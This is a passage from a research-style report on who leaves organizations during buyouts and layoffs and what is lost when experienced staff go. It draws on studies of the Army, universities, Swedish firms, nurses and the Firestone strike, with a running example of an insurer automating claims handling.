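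Two decades later, Patterson, Petkun and Skimmyhorn (2025) studied the Army again with a stronger design in *Bonuses, Buy-outs, and Worker Sorting in the Public Sector*. The Army made offers to everyone of a given rank and occupation, whatever their ability, and changed the terms as its needs changed. The researchers could therefore compare similar soldiers with and without an offer at different levels of ability. Buyouts had less than half as much effect on soldiers in the top third of test scores as on those in the bottom third, and almost no effect on the quarter of soldiers who had been promoted fastest.

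Patterson and colleagues also examined bonuses for staying. A $10,000 offer made the average soldier 2.1 percentage points more likely to re-enlist, but it made a soldier who had scored ten points below average on the test 2.8 points more likely to do so. So lower-scoring soldiers responded more to cash whether the Army was paying them to leave or to stay. Differences in outside job offers don't easily explain both results. Patterson and colleagues suggest that more able soldiers may be less short of cash, more patient or more attached to military service.

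In their re-enlistment data, which cover 1997 to 2015, soldiers who left had higher test scores, on average, than those who re-enlisted. An employer can therefore steadily lose its abler people through ordinary departures while its buyouts appeal mainly to everyone else. Anyone who compared leavers with stayers in a buyout year could blame the buyout for a loss that was happening anyway. The claims department might make this mistake if its best handlers were already moving to other insurers before it offered nine months' salary to staff who left.

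### What rehiring shows

Economists have used rehiring as a sign of mistaken selection mainly in developing countries, where few governments keep the records needed for a study like Cornell's. *Cross-Country Evidence on Public Sector Retrenchment* (Haltiwanger and Singh, 1999) covers 41 programmes in 37 developing and transition economies, based chiefly on internal World Bank documents and interviews with the bank's staff. Such sources can show how a government made its cuts and how large they were, but are unlikely to show whether the people who left were good at their jobs.

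The rehiring rates that Rama cites are percentages of programmes, so they do not measure the share of leavers who came back. A government may also fill the vacated jobs with different people, which would mean it misjudged how many staff it needed, though perhaps not which ones.

The University of California rehired many of the people who accepted its early-retirement offers. At its Los Angeles campus, 80 percent of the professors who accepted returned to active service for at least a while, mostly to teach one or more courses. In a 1998 survey of people who had left across the university, almost 70 percent of respondents were still working, and 40 percent were working part-time for the university. Recalls remained higher for years because departments needed people to teach.

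It is hard to call this mistaken selection, because the university had replaced a tenured salary with a pension from another fund and a small fee for each course, and could still draw on much of the professors' knowledge. Cornell's terms also let people return to temporary jobs at any time and to regular ones after three years. Such arrangements could be valuable to an employer that discovers, months after automating a task, that it needs someone who remembers the old process. They depend on the former employee living nearby and being willing to return, which is more likely for a retired professor than for someone with a new full-time job.

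### When the best people might accept

Many personnel managers believe that buyouts cause an organization to lose its best people. An article in Workforce, a magazine for the profession, warned that the employees most likely to accept are "probably your top performers". Its reasons were largely the theoretical ones, that pay lags behind ability and that able people have better options elsewhere. It added that able people foresee years of frozen budgets if they stay. Packages also tend to grow with seniority. The article gave no figures on who had accepted buyouts. PPIAF's account of Sri Lanka supports the same view, but it draws on programme experience rather than individual records.

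On average, the studies of Cornell, California and the armed forces all found the opposite of adverse selection. The military evidence is especially hard to reconcile with the argument about pay. Army pay depends on rank, length of service and family circumstances, and only indirectly on ability. Able soldiers should therefore have gained the most by leaving, but the payments had the least effect on their decisions.

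But most of the civilian evidence comes from people close to retirement. Pencavel points out that when the alternative to a job is retirement, who leaves depends on who most wants to stop working rather than who could earn the most elsewhere, and people who are doing well at their work may be the least eager to stop. He cites studies in which professors had no special offer to retire, and the better-paid ones were less likely to do so at any given age. An early-retirement offer may simply bring forward departures that would have followed the same pattern.

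The later employment of people who accepted offers fits this explanation. Pencavel reports Charles Brown's analysis of a national survey of Americans who were in their fifties or just over 60 in 1992. Nearly half of those who accepted early-retirement offers were in paid work two years later. Those who had gone back to work earned about 40 percent less per hour than before and worked about eleven fewer hours a week. Most of them had evidently not left for a better-paid job.

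The findings on experience are much more certain than those on quality. An offer limited to people over 55 with ten years of service can only remove older, long-serving staff, and within that group the oldest and longest-serving are the most likely to leave. At Cornell, staff with 36 or more years of service were about 15 percentage points more likely to accept than those with 10 to 15 years. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of tenured professors at the University of California fell by 25 percent among those aged 56 to 60, 55 percent among those aged 61 to 65, and 71 percent among those over 65.

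None of the quality measures captures the firm-specific knowledge that these people took with them. A professor who had stopped publishing might have been the only person who knew why the department had abandoned a laboratory procedure.

Offers open to younger staff are different because those who leave usually take another job. The military studies are the closest evidence and are somewhat reassuring. But they are a doubtful guide to offices, because attachment to military life may keep able soldiers from leaving in a way that attachment to an insurer would not. The test scores also date from before the soldiers had learned their jobs, although the results for promotion speed point in the same direction.

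The state of the job market may matter as much as age. Cornell made its offer during a severe recession, and California's professors and the soldiers of 1992 also decided when unemployment was high. Good outside offers were scarce, which would have kept people like A where they were. None of these studies compares the same offer in a strong market and a weak one. The practitioners' claim is most plausible where employees' skills are in high demand and the offer reaches people of all ages. Both conditions may hold for many of the staff covered by Microsoft's and Google's 2026 offers.

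Exclusions also affect the result, sometimes by accident. Cornell's rule on research grants excluded a group whose skills other universities might well have wanted. The Army chose its eligible groups so that many would accept. Asch and Warner predicted that take-up would have been lower among the soldiers it left out. At the University of California, the Berkeley campus made its third offer slightly less generous than the other campuses did, because its faculty were older and its administrators feared losing too many from important programmes. The administrators could not choose among the volunteers.

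The US government's deferred resignation programme of 2025 combined several of these conditions. It let most civilian federal employees of any age resign and keep their pay for several months, usually without having to work. Well over 100,000 people accepted. The offer would have appealed to marketable specialists and people near retirement. Because the administration was also preparing layoffs, it would also have appealed to employees who feared dismissal and had no better job to go to. Counts by age, occupation and length of service can measure how much experience agencies lost, but not whether the better employees left. Relative pay would be an even weaker guide to employees' quality than it was at Cornell, because most federal salaries depend much more on grade and length of service than on individual merit.

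## Records of layoffs and of the resignations that follow

Employees decide whether to take a buyout, but in a layoff the employer decides whom to dismiss, and the people it keeps then decide whether to stay. Few data sets cover both decisions, so researchers have mostly studied them separately.

### Whom employers lay off

Gibbons and Katz tested their model of layoffs on American surveys from 1984 and 1986 that asked people why they had lost their jobs. They compared people laid off by employers that stayed in business with people whose plants had closed. In the model, only the first group should look less able to other employers. Among white-collar workers, those laid off spent longer unemployed and earned less in their next jobs than similar people from closed plants, although the two groups had earned about the same before. The differences were much smaller among blue-collar workers,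 which fits the model because seniority rules often decide who is laid off from blue-collar jobs.

These results show how other employers judged laid-off workers, and those judgements may often have been unfair. People who lose jobs at large, high-paying companies may take bigger pay cuts than equally able people from small plants that close. Those still working at a plant on its last day are also not a random sample of its staff. A reader of the blog post *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* (2008) quoted the abstract of a study that found that workers who left closing plants in the final six months had earned significantly more than those who stayed to the end. If the most able workers had already left, Gibbons and Katz were comparing laid-off workers with a weaker group than usual, and employers may have chosen whom to lay off more carefully than the comparison suggests.

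Swedish records allow a more direct test. Between 1968 and 2009, every Swedish man had to take military enlistment tests at about age 18. A written test measured cognitive ability, including vocabulary, spatial reasoning and technical comprehension. A psychologist interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, including persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Seim (2019), in *On the incidence and effects of job displacement*, linked these scores to records of all workers displaced in Sweden from 2002 to 2004. Men with low scores of either kind were significantly more likely to lose their jobs than men with high scores.

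Employers may not have picked out the low scorers, though. Part of the pattern could arise because low scorers were more likely to work in industries that were shedding jobs, or because they had changed jobs more often and so had less seniority. The scores also don't measure what the men later learned at work.

France has no equivalent test, so *Who Gets to Stay?* (Margolis and Montana, 2024) estimated each worker's quality from the part of their pay that stays with them when they change employers, compared with peers in the same labour market. The study found that, of the factors it examined, quality mattered most for who lost their job in a mass layoff. A worker whose quality was one standard deviation higher was 2.99 percent less likely to be laid off. A mismatch between a worker's skills and the firm's needs raised the risk by 1.23 percent per standard deviation for social skills and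 1.00 percent for cognitive skills. Being expensive relative to the market rate changed the risk by only 0.13 percent.

The size of these effects is unclear because the paper's introduction gives them as percentages, while the linear probability model it uses normally produces percentage points. In a layoff that removed one worker in five, a reduction of 2.99 percentage points would lower a better worker's risk from 20 percent to 17 percent, while a reduction of 2.99 percent would lower it only to 19.4 percent. Quality ranks first on either reading, but if the figures are percentages, it would give a good worker very little protection.

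Margolis and Montana identified mass layoffs from the number of people who left within 30 days, without separating dismissals from other departures, so some of the people they counted as displaced may have resigned. If those were good workers with offers elsewhere, the employers chose whom to dismiss more selectively than the estimates suggest.

French employers also used layoffs to change the kind of work they did. Compared with similar firms that had made no mass layoff, they came to rely more on jobs that need social skills and less on jobs that need manual or cognitive skills. French law gives them a reason to make these changes all at once, because each additional dismissal costs less than the one before. An employer that selects people in this way is judging them against a plan for the future that may be wrong. For example, an insurer that expects an AI system to read its files will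 see little need for people who read files closely, and could dismiss the people who are best at catching errors.

### Last in, first out

A last-in-first-out rule removes most of this choice by requiring employers to dismiss their newest staff first. Swedish law imposes the rule on firms with 11 or more employees. Research that Baghai and colleagues cite suggests that the rule constrains employers. When Sweden relaxed it for smaller firms in 2001, both hiring and separations rose at those firms.

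Suppose the insurer has to lay off six of its forty claims handlers. If it goes by ratings, the woman with nineteen years' service and middling reviews is at some risk. Under a last-in-first-out rule she is almost certainly safe, even if her supervisor is unaware of what she knows. The rule protects firm-specific knowledge to the extent that people acquire it through long service. But the insurer loses its six newest handlers, however able they are, and they may include the only people who have worked with a similar AI system elsewhere.

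An early-retirement offer, by contrast, leads experienced staff to leave. An employer that makes such an offer and then lays off its newest staff is left with those in mid-career.

The rule should also affect how people fare after losing their jobs, because a dismissal by hiring date, like a plant closing, is no sign of low ability. Cederlöf (2024), in *Reconsidering the cost of job loss*, used the Swedish rule to compare workers whose hiring dates put them just on either side of the cutoff. Workers who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs eventually recovered all their lost earnings. Only workers dismissed in mass layoffs had permanent losses, and they also spent longer out of work. The full recovery after smaller layoffs is consistent with dismissal by seniority carrying little stigma. The losses after mass layoffs may come more from hundreds of people looking for similar jobs in one place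 than from stigma.

### How many people resign after a layoff

Nyberg's warning to Marketplace about unintended departures rests partly on his own research. In *Keeping your headcount when all about you are losing theirs*, Trevor and Nyberg (2008) compared companies in several industries and found that those that had cut staff went on to have higher voluntary turnover. According to a press release quoted in *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs*, which gives figures for some 200 companies, those that laid off 0.5 percent of their workforce had an average turnover rate of 13 percent, 2.6 percentage points higher than companies that had made no cuts, or about five more voluntary departures for each person laid off.

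University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Layoffs That Don't Break Your Company* also reports that cutting the workforce by 1 percent leads to a 31 percent increase in voluntary turnover the next year. Turnover averaged 10.4 percent at companies that made no cuts, so a 31 percent increase adds about 3.2 points, for a rate of 13.6 percent. If the figures for the two layoff sizes come from the same estimates, doubling the layoff from 0.5 to 1 percent of staff adds only about 0.6 points to turnover, and making any layoff at all would matter much more than its size.

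Some of the extra resignations might have happened without layoffs, however, because companies that lay people off differ from those that don't. Staff at a company that is losing customers, for example, have reasons to leave whether or not it dismisses anyone. Trevor and Nyberg found that lower commitment to the organization explained part of the link between layoffs and resignations, as we would expect if layoffs drive people away, but a company's poor prospects could also reduce commitment.

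Trevor and Nyberg found fewer additional resignations after layoffs at companies that had procedures employees could regard as fair, or benefits that tied people to the organization. *Who can downsize without detriment?* (2009) lists several of these benefits, including paid sabbaticals, on-site childcare, flexible hours and defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement. Practices that help people develop their careers strengthened the effect of layoffs on resignations, probably because training in general skills makes it easier to get a job elsewhere, and a layoff gives people a reason to leave. An employer that trains its staff in widely used AI tools shortly before cutting jobs may have the same problem.

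In *Downsizing Effects on Survivors*, Maertz, Wiley and colleagues (2010) analyzed a survey of 13,683 American employees. People whose employers had recently made layoffs were more inclined to leave than people whose employers had not cut jobs, but the difference was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. They also felt less secure in their jobs, by nearly half a standard deviation. The researchers adjusted for employees' opinions of their managers' communication and ethics. Layoffs may damage both opinions, so the adjustment could hide part of the effect.

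The survey also covered people whose employers had moved work to outside contractors or to other countries. When this happened without layoffs, employees were no more inclined to leave than those whose employers had made no cuts. Giving work to an AI system resembles outsourcing because someone or something else takes over the work. The survey results suggest that employees react more to seeing colleagues lose their jobs than to losing the work. An insurer that automated claims and moved its handlers to other duties might therefore avoid most of the resignations, although the survey was conducted from 2003 to 2005 and its respondents were not thinking about AI.

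### Which people resign

None of these studies shows whether the people who resigned were good at their jobs. *The Hidden Costs of Layoffs* describes them as "probably the higher quality ones", but as evidence it offers only the argument that such people have better prospects.

The best evidence comes from the personnel records of a large American retailer, which include performance ratings and the reason for each departure. Sajjadiani, Kammeyer-Mueller and Benson (2023) used these records in *Who Is Leaving and Why?* to follow 1,620 stores for 22 months. The records covered about a million employees, according to the University of British Columbia press release *When employees leave their jobs, coworkers call it quits* (2023).

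The researchers treated each store as a system in which one departure can lead to others. On average, a layoff led to 2.2 further resignations, a resignation led to 0.23, and a dismissal for cause led to 0.17. Resignations rose soonest and most sharply after a layoff announcement. They rose more slowly but for longer after a colleague's resignation. Sima Sajjadiani said this is because people take the departure as a sign of better opportunities elsewhere and begin to look. The effect of a dismissal was small and soon faded.

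Advisory Board's *When an employee leaves, will others follow?* (2023), drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, gives separate quit rates for the top 40 percent and bottom 40 percent of performers at a retailer. The rates are probably monthly, since the retailer had high turnover.

| Group | Usual quit rate | In the six months after a layoff announcement | After a low performer's dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
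| High performers | 1.5% | about 2% | 1.43% |
| Low performers | 2.01% | 2.15% | 2.24% |

After a layoff announcement, the quit rate rose by about a third among high performers and by only 7 percent among low performers. Sajjadiani attributed the difference to high performers usually having more options and starting to look for another job before they find out whether they are on the list. The retailer normally lost a larger share of its low performers than of its high performers, and layoffs nearly eliminated that advantage. High performers made up about 43 percent of the quits in these two groups in normal times and 48 percent after an announcement. Because they were still slightly less likely to quit than low performers, the resignations were not adverse selection in the strict sense.

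At the retailer, high performers became slightly less likely to quit after a low performer was dismissed, perhaps because they thought the company was maintaining its standards. But when the retailer laid off high performers, Sajjadiani said, both high and low performers began to leave because they concluded that hard work would not protect them. An employer that lays off high performers may therefore lose more of them through the resignations that follow.

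The retailer's ratings have the same limits as the insurer's, and shop work probably depends less on old, unwritten knowledge than claims handling does. The published comparison also leaves out the middle fifth of performers, and the claims handler, whose reviews were middling, might well have been in that group.

### Who leaves a firm that is about to fail

Baghai and colleagues studied firms in much deeper trouble: 2,448 Swedish firms that filed for bankruptcy or court-supervised reorganization between 2003 and 2011. The median firm had 18 employees. The researchers paired each firm with another in the same industry that did not fail. Five years before the filing, the two firms had been similar in size, debts, profits, wages and average staff ability.

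The researchers measured ability by adding each man's cognitive and noncognitive scores from the enlistment tests. They classed the top 5 percent in each firm as its most able workers. In firms with fewer than 20 tested men, they classed whoever had the highest score as most able, so the group made up about 11 percent of the sample. They counted a man as leaving if he had a different main employer the following year and had not claimed unemployment benefits in between.

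In the three years before bankruptcy, a worker's chance of leaving in a given year rose by an average of 6.7 percentage points, compared with earlier years and with the matched firms. For the most able workers, it rose by 4.2 points more than for their colleagues. Baghai and colleagues divided 4.2 by 6.7 and concluded that the most able were roughly 65 percent more likely to leave than the average worker. But the 65 percent compares increases in the chance of leaving, not how often the two groups left. About 19 percent of workers in the whole sample left in a typical year, and an extra 4.2 points is less than a quarter of that.

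The study's estimates can also be used to work out how much likelier the most able were to leave than their colleagues, in percentage points a year:

| Firms | Four and five years before the bankruptcy | The last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Matched firms that survived | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The gap grew by only 1.3 points in the firms that failed. The other 2.9 points of the 4.2-point estimate come from the surviving firms, where the gap shrank over the same years, perhaps because the able people who wanted to move had already done so. Baghai and colleagues assume that the gap would have shrunk just as much in the failing firms if they had stayed healthy, which is reasonable because the two groups had followed similar paths in earlier years. Most of the estimated effect is therefore a narrowing that was expected but did not happen, and a manager at a failing firm would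 have noticed a much smaller change. When the researchers controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given year, the estimate fell to 2.0 points.

### Telling resignations from dismissals

Swedish records don't give the reason a job ended, so the failing firms might have dismissed their most able workers to save money. Baghai and colleagues checked this in several ways. They controlled for wages, so the result does not simply reflect firms cutting their most expensive staff. They also found that workers at failing firms were 3 percentage points more likely than others to become unemployed, but the increase was no larger for the most able. The unemployment comparison is not conclusive, because able people who lose their jobs may find new ones before claiming benefits.

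The last-in-first-out rule provided a better check. If 20 people leave a firm of 100 and the employer has dismissed them all by the rule, they should be the 20 most recent hires. Anyone with longer service who leaves probably resigned. Among people who left failing firms with 11 or more employees, about 28 percent had served too long for the rule to explain their departure. The most able were about 3 percentage points more likely than other leavers to be in this group, which supports the view that they chose to go.

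The failing firms kept hiring able people at the same rate as other firms, so they did not seem to want fewer of them. But they didn't hire enough to replace those who left.

Alternatively, the departures may have caused the bankruptcies. To rule this out, the researchers looked at exporters whose trouble had started outside the firm. When the Swedish krona rises sharply against the currencies of a firm's customers, the firm's exports lose value through no fault of its staff. Each firm sells to a different mix of countries, so an exchange-rate movement that hurts one firm may not affect another. The researchers counted the worst 5 percent of these movements as shocks and compared exporters that had entered the period with high debts to those that had entered with low debts.

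After a currency shock, only the exporters with high debts became more likely to go bankrupt. Their risk of filing within about three years rose by 0.7 percentage points, half the average risk of 1.4 percent. In an ordinary year, the most able workers were 3.6 points more likely to leave than their colleagues. After a shock, this gap widened by 1.4 points in firms with high debts and did not change in firms with low debts. The shocks came from the currency markets, so the departures cannot have caused the firms' trouble.

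The study measures general skill almost exclusively. Baghai and colleagues chose the enlistment scores to study abilities that any employer would value. They included length of service in their calculations but did not treat it as a measure of firm-specific knowledge, since a long-serving employee may have valuable knowledge or may just be resistant to change. The men with the highest scores left early, but as bankruptcy approached, departures rose about as much among people who had been at the firm for less than three years as among those who had been there longer. The sample also excludes nearly all women.

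### Why a profitable firm may be different

Unlike a company that is running out of cash, one that brings in AI to raise its profits can offer its best people raises, bonuses or a credible promise that their jobs are safe. The exporters with low debts are the closest Swedish equivalent. Their sales fell as much as the other exporters' did, but they lost no more of their most able workers than usual, so it was doubt about the firm's survival, and not bad news alone, that drove such workers out.

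Profitable companies can still make their staff feel insecure. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes an engineer at Meta who had put the chance of being laid off at 50 percent and wanted more stability. The engineer resigned after the founder of an AI start-up offered more equity. Another engineer planned to quit and start a business, but managers persuaded him to stay until the end of the year by hinting at a large grant of shares. These stories show how a rich company can delay a resignation, and that it may not try hard enough or soon enough. Two stories can't show whether Meta was losing its best engineers.

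People also leave profitable firms because the job has become less attractive. Baylor University's *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* found that turnover rose by an average of 13 to 14 percent after employers ordered staff back to the office, and that the most valuable employees were among the most likely to leave. The increase was nearly three times as large among women as among men. A return-to-office order does not threaten anyone's job, so these departures are closer to the kind Hirschman described. The insurer could lose careful claims handlers in the same way even if its profits are rising.

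AI may also change what other employers offer. When a single Swedish firm failed, its able workers could move to competitors that were doing well. If every insurer is automating claims at the same time, a claims handler has fewer places to go and may stay despite the risk. Those who leave may be people with skills useful outside the occupation, such as a handler who can also write software. Neither the Swedish data, which end in 2011, nor the retailer's can show how large this effect is.

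### When resignations outweigh the layoff

Layoffs mostly remove people whom the employer rates below average, but the resignations that follow can remove people it wanted to keep. Whether the workforce ends up stronger or weaker depends on how well the employer chooses whom to lay off, how many people then resign, and how many of those are strong performers.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 500 strong and 500 weak. It lays off ten people and judges them fairly well, so eight are weak and two are strong. Strong employees now outnumber weak ones by six, 498 to 492. The table shows what happens next in three cases, counting only the resignations that the layoff caused.

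| Extra resignations | Strong employees who resign | Weak employees who resign | Strong employees left | Weak employees left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 494 | 491 |
| 22 | 11 | 11 | 487 | 481 |
| 22 | 17 | 5 | 481 | 487 |

In this example, strong employees outnumber weak ones by six after the layoff. If five extra people resign, four of them strong, the lead falls to three. If 22 resign, split evenly between strong and weak, the lead stays at six, but the company has far fewer staff than it intended. If 17 of the 22 are strong, the weak outnumber the strong by six, and the resignations have more than cancelled the effect of the layoff.

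The third case uses the retailer's figure of 2.2 extra resignations per layoff, so ten layoffs lead to 22. The retailer's quit rate rose by about 0.5 points among high performers and 0.14 among low performers, so high performers accounted for about 78 percent of the increase, or 17 of the 22 people. It is unknown whether these figures would hold for an office, and they may not hold for large cuts even in retail. If Trevor and Nyberg's results mean that the size of a layoff matters less than whether one happens, a company that dismissed 200 people would see far fewer than 440 extra resignations. Its choice of whom to dismiss would then affect the makeup of its remaining staff more than the resignations would.

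More generally, let *w* be the share of laid-off people who are weak, *n* the number of extra resignations per layoff, and *s* the share of those who resign who are strong. If the company starts with equal numbers of strong and weak employees, the resignations outweigh the layoff when

*n*(2*s* − 1) > 2*w* − 1

With *w* at 80 percent and *s* at 78 percent, slightly more than one extra resignation per layoff is enough to weaken the workforce. If only 60 percent of those who resign are strong, it takes more than three. If the employer chooses whom to lay off no better than chance, *w* is 50 percent and the right-hand side is zero, so the workforce gets weaker whenever more than half of those who resign are strong. A last-in-first-out rule is close to choosing by chance if new and long-serving staff are equally able. It protects experience but gives the employer no gain in ability to offset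 later resignations.

A strong employee here means one the employer rates highly, so the insurer may count its most careful readers as weak and lay them off. Some of the highly rated handlers who also read carefully may then resign. In that case, the effects of the layoffs and the resignations no longer offset each other, because both remove people who catch errors.

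## Natural experiments on what is lost when experienced people go

Employers usually cut staff for a reason, such as falling sales or new technology, that can affect the quality of their work even if nobody leaves. If an insurer's error rate rises in the year after a staff buyout, the cause may be the departures, a new AI system or a backlog of claims. Comparing the insurer with a rival that kept its staff doesn't identify the cause, since the rival may have kept them only because its business was better.

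Researchers get around this problem by studying departures that the employer did not plan, such as those caused by deaths, strikes or changes in the law. In a *natural experiment* like this, an outside event removes people from some workplaces but not from similar ones. If the two groups of workplaces had followed the same trend until then, a difference that appears afterwards is probably due to the loss of those people.

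These studies provide little evidence about who leaves first, since a person who dies suddenly has not weighed an outside option. They bear mainly on the third link, whether losing people lets more errors through. Unlike someone who has a stroke, a claims handler who accepts a buyout may have weeks to tell colleagues about the broker's clause. But an employer normally tries to fill the post after a death and not after a buyout. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low for a workforce reduction.

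### Sudden deaths in firms and laboratories

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) used German social security records to study about 34,000 deaths between 1980 and 2007. The researchers chose firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees, where losing one person makes a visible difference. To focus on sudden deaths, they excluded anyone aged 65 or over and anyone with a hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years. They paired each firm with a similar one where an employee of the same age, sex, education and pay level had not died. The average person who died was 46 and had worked for about nine years at a firm of 14 people.

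In the year after a worker died, full-time colleagues earned about €187 more, a rise of 0.7 percent, and were slightly more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all the remaining staff came to about €4,241, or 13 percent of the dead worker's annual salary. Pay would not have changed if employers could easily hire an equally good replacement. The firms also hired more people, who were older and more experienced than their usual recruits. Evidently the employers wanted someone like the person they had lost, and paid more to keep their existing staff until they found one.

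Jäger and colleagues then used a model of hiring and pay to estimate how much replacing a worker must cost to explain this behaviour. Their estimate was 65 to 278 percent of a year's salary, while surveys of employers' recruitment and training costs usually give about one month's pay. The surveys count advertisements and training days but leave out the knowledge a recruit will lack, which employers also consider when deciding whether to grant a raise. However, the larger figure is an inference from pay, and the records contain no usable data on revenue or productivity, so the study cannot show that the firms produced less or made more mistakes.

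The rise in colleagues' pay lasted longest when the person who died had been at the firm for more than ten years. When a manager or specialist died, colleagues' pay fell, especially in other occupations, as we would expect if their work was worth less without that person. This group included people in charge of scheduling, supplies and quality control. Few of them died, so the estimate is imprecise, but it is the study's only result on people whose job includes checking.

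In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who had died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' publication output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss depended more on whether they had worked on similar ideas to the academic who died than on whether they had worked in the same place. According to an MIT News article on an early draft, projects already under way did not suffer, and the decline appeared only several years after the death. A manager checking for damage six months after a similar departure would therefore not yet have seen any.

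An expert's death can also make room for others. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field but outsiders published markedly more. A long-serving claims handler may have habits that nobody dares to question until she leaves. But the outsiders were trained scientists with ideas of their own, and the handler's colleagues may not realize that her habits are open to question.

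### Nurses who know the ward

Hospital records come closer to measuring mistakes. In *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) studied 907,993 patients on 151 wards in US Veterans Administration hospitals. They compared each patient's length of stay with the length predicted from the diagnosis. Nurses can lengthen a stay by making errors in routine care, missing abnormal symptoms, or failing to pass on what a doctor needs to know.

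A ward's mix of nurses changes from month to month as people take holidays, fall ill, retire or join. Bartel and colleagues compared each ward with itself in other months of the same year, so lasting differences between hospitals could not affect the result. These changes are less clearly accidental than a death, but nurses were no more likely to leave or transfer after a month of unusually long patient stays, and managers rarely moved staff between similar wards.

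When the average registered nurse had one more year of experience on the ward, patients' stays were 1.33 percent shorter, or about two hours off an average stay of about six days. Experience elsewhere in the same hospital, or earlier in a nursing career, made no measurable difference once the researchers had accounted for time on the ward. An extra hour of a staff nurse's time per patient per day shortened stays by 3.4 percent, but an extra hour from a temporary contract nurse from an outside agency did not shorten them. Earlier research had found the two groups similar in education and experience, so the difference was probably that contract nurses didn't know the ward's equipment, routines and people.

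That knowledge kept growing for years. Shifting a tenth of the nursing hours from nurses in their first year on the ward to nurses with one to two years there shortened stays by 0.7 percent. Shifting the same hours to nurses with nine to ten years there shortened stays by 2.5 percent.

Departures also disrupted the team. Stays were about 0.75 percent longer in a month when a nurse with at least a year on the ward had left and nobody had joined, on top of the effect of losing that nurse's experience. The estimate is only weakly significant, and it shrank by about 70 percent when the researchers also counted departures of first-year nurses, who had less time to build working relationships. An arrival lengthened stays by about as much as a departure, so an employer that immediately replaces everyone who leaves does not avoid the disruption.

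This is good evidence that firm-specific knowledge affects the quality of work and that experience gained elsewhere is a poor substitute, but the effects are small. Bartel and colleagues also found no significant link between nurse staffing and complications such as infections. These complications were very rare on the wards studied, so even with nearly a million patients, it is hard to tell whether experienced staff prevent rare and serious errors.

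### A shortage of nurses in Denmark

In 1994, the Danish government began offering parents up to a year's leave for each child aged eight or under. Many nurses took it, and employers could not find enough licensed nurses to replace them. Friedrich and Hackmann (2021), in *The Returns to Nursing*, estimate that the number of nurses at work fell by 15 percent in hospitals and 10 percent in nursing homes. Eligibility depended on the age of a nurse's children, so the policy, unlike a buyout, did not especially attract people with good outside offers.

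Hospitals readmitted many more heart-attack patients within 30 days, but there was no sign that more patients died there. Deaths rose sharply in nursing homes. Medical Xpress (2021) reports an estimate that each 1 percent reduction in nurses raised the one-year death rate among residents aged 85 and over by 1.9 percent. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017), an earlier draft, put the increase at about 1,700 deaths a year.

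The draft attributes the difference partly to how many doctors were also watching the patients. Hospitals had about three nurses for each doctor, and doctors diagnosed and treated the most complicated cases. Nursing homes had about 300 nurses for each doctor, and the doctors relied largely on what the nurses told them. A nurse who had less time with each resident was more likely to overlook one who was getting worse. Consistent with this explanation, the records show that fewer of the sickest residents went to hospital and more died of circulatory and respiratory diseases that a hospital could have treated.

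To limit the harm, hospitals also coordinated their nurses' leave, sent some non-urgent patients to hospitals with smaller shortages, and postponed new technologies that would have taken up staff time. An employer that cuts staff because it has bought an AI system cannot easily postpone new technology, since it has to learn to use the system with fewer people.

The Danish study shows the effect of having fewer nurses, but not whether experienced nurses matter more, because parents of young children are unlikely to have been the longest-serving staff. For the claims department, the closest comparison is a cut that leaves each remaining handler with less time per file, which could let more errors through even if the employer chose perfectly whom to dismiss.

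### Tires made during a labour dispute

In July 1994, workers at Firestone's tire plant in Decatur, Illinois, went on strike. The company had demanded 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night, and 30 percent lower pay for new hires. By May 1995, 1,048 replacement workers were working alongside 371 permanent employees. The union offered to end the strike that month, but the company took strikers back only gradually, and the two sides did not sign a contract until December 1996.

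In August 2000, Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tires because the tread could suddenly separate from the steel belts. Lawyers and members of Congress suspected that replacement workers used during a labor dispute at Firestone's Decatur plant had made defective tires, which was plausible because workers still made tires largely by hand. In *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, Krueger and Mas (2002) compared tires made in Decatur during the dispute with those made there at other times and with those from other Firestone plants. Four years after production, the Decatur tires were about 15 times more likely to have led to a claim against the company than tires from other plants, according to NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*. Krueger and Mas estimated that the extra defects caused more than 40 deaths.

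Firestone blamed the design of the Ford Explorer and the low tire pressure that Ford recommended. But the Decatur tires also did worse in Firestone's own engineering tests, which held speed, load and pressure constant.

Krueger and Mas put much of the blame for the defects on the labor conflict itself, because lost experience alone doesn't explain their timing. Defects peaked in early 1994, when the experienced workers were still there and the company had just demanded concessions, and again in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. If inexperience had been the main cause, the worst tires should have come from the period in between, when replacements made up most of the workforce. Angry or exhausted workers may take less care, and those who aren't speaking to each other can't easily pass on warnings about a fault.

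An employer can therefore keep everyone who knows how to catch mistakes and still have more mistakes if those people feel badly treated. The same could happen among the people who remain after a harsh layoff. Krueger and Mas advise caution in applying their results elsewhere, because they studied a single firm and could do so only because its tires had failed so badly. The defects took years of driving to come to light, and production figures from 1995 would have shown little sign of them.

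### Retirements that did not lower test scores

The main finding on the other side comes from Illinois, where public schools lost a tenth of their teachers in two years. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim (2013), in *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement*, studied the state's temporary early-retirement offer in the school years ending in 1993 and 1994. The median teacher who retired had 27 years of experience, and the replacement had less than three. If long experience is hard to replace, pupils' results should have suffered.

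The offer covered the whole state, so no unaffected schools could serve as a comparison. But a school with many teachers who had 15 or more years of experience could lose more of them than a school with few. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim compared how grade 3, 6 and 8 mathematics and reading scores changed in the two kinds of school. Before the offer, scores in both had followed similar trends.

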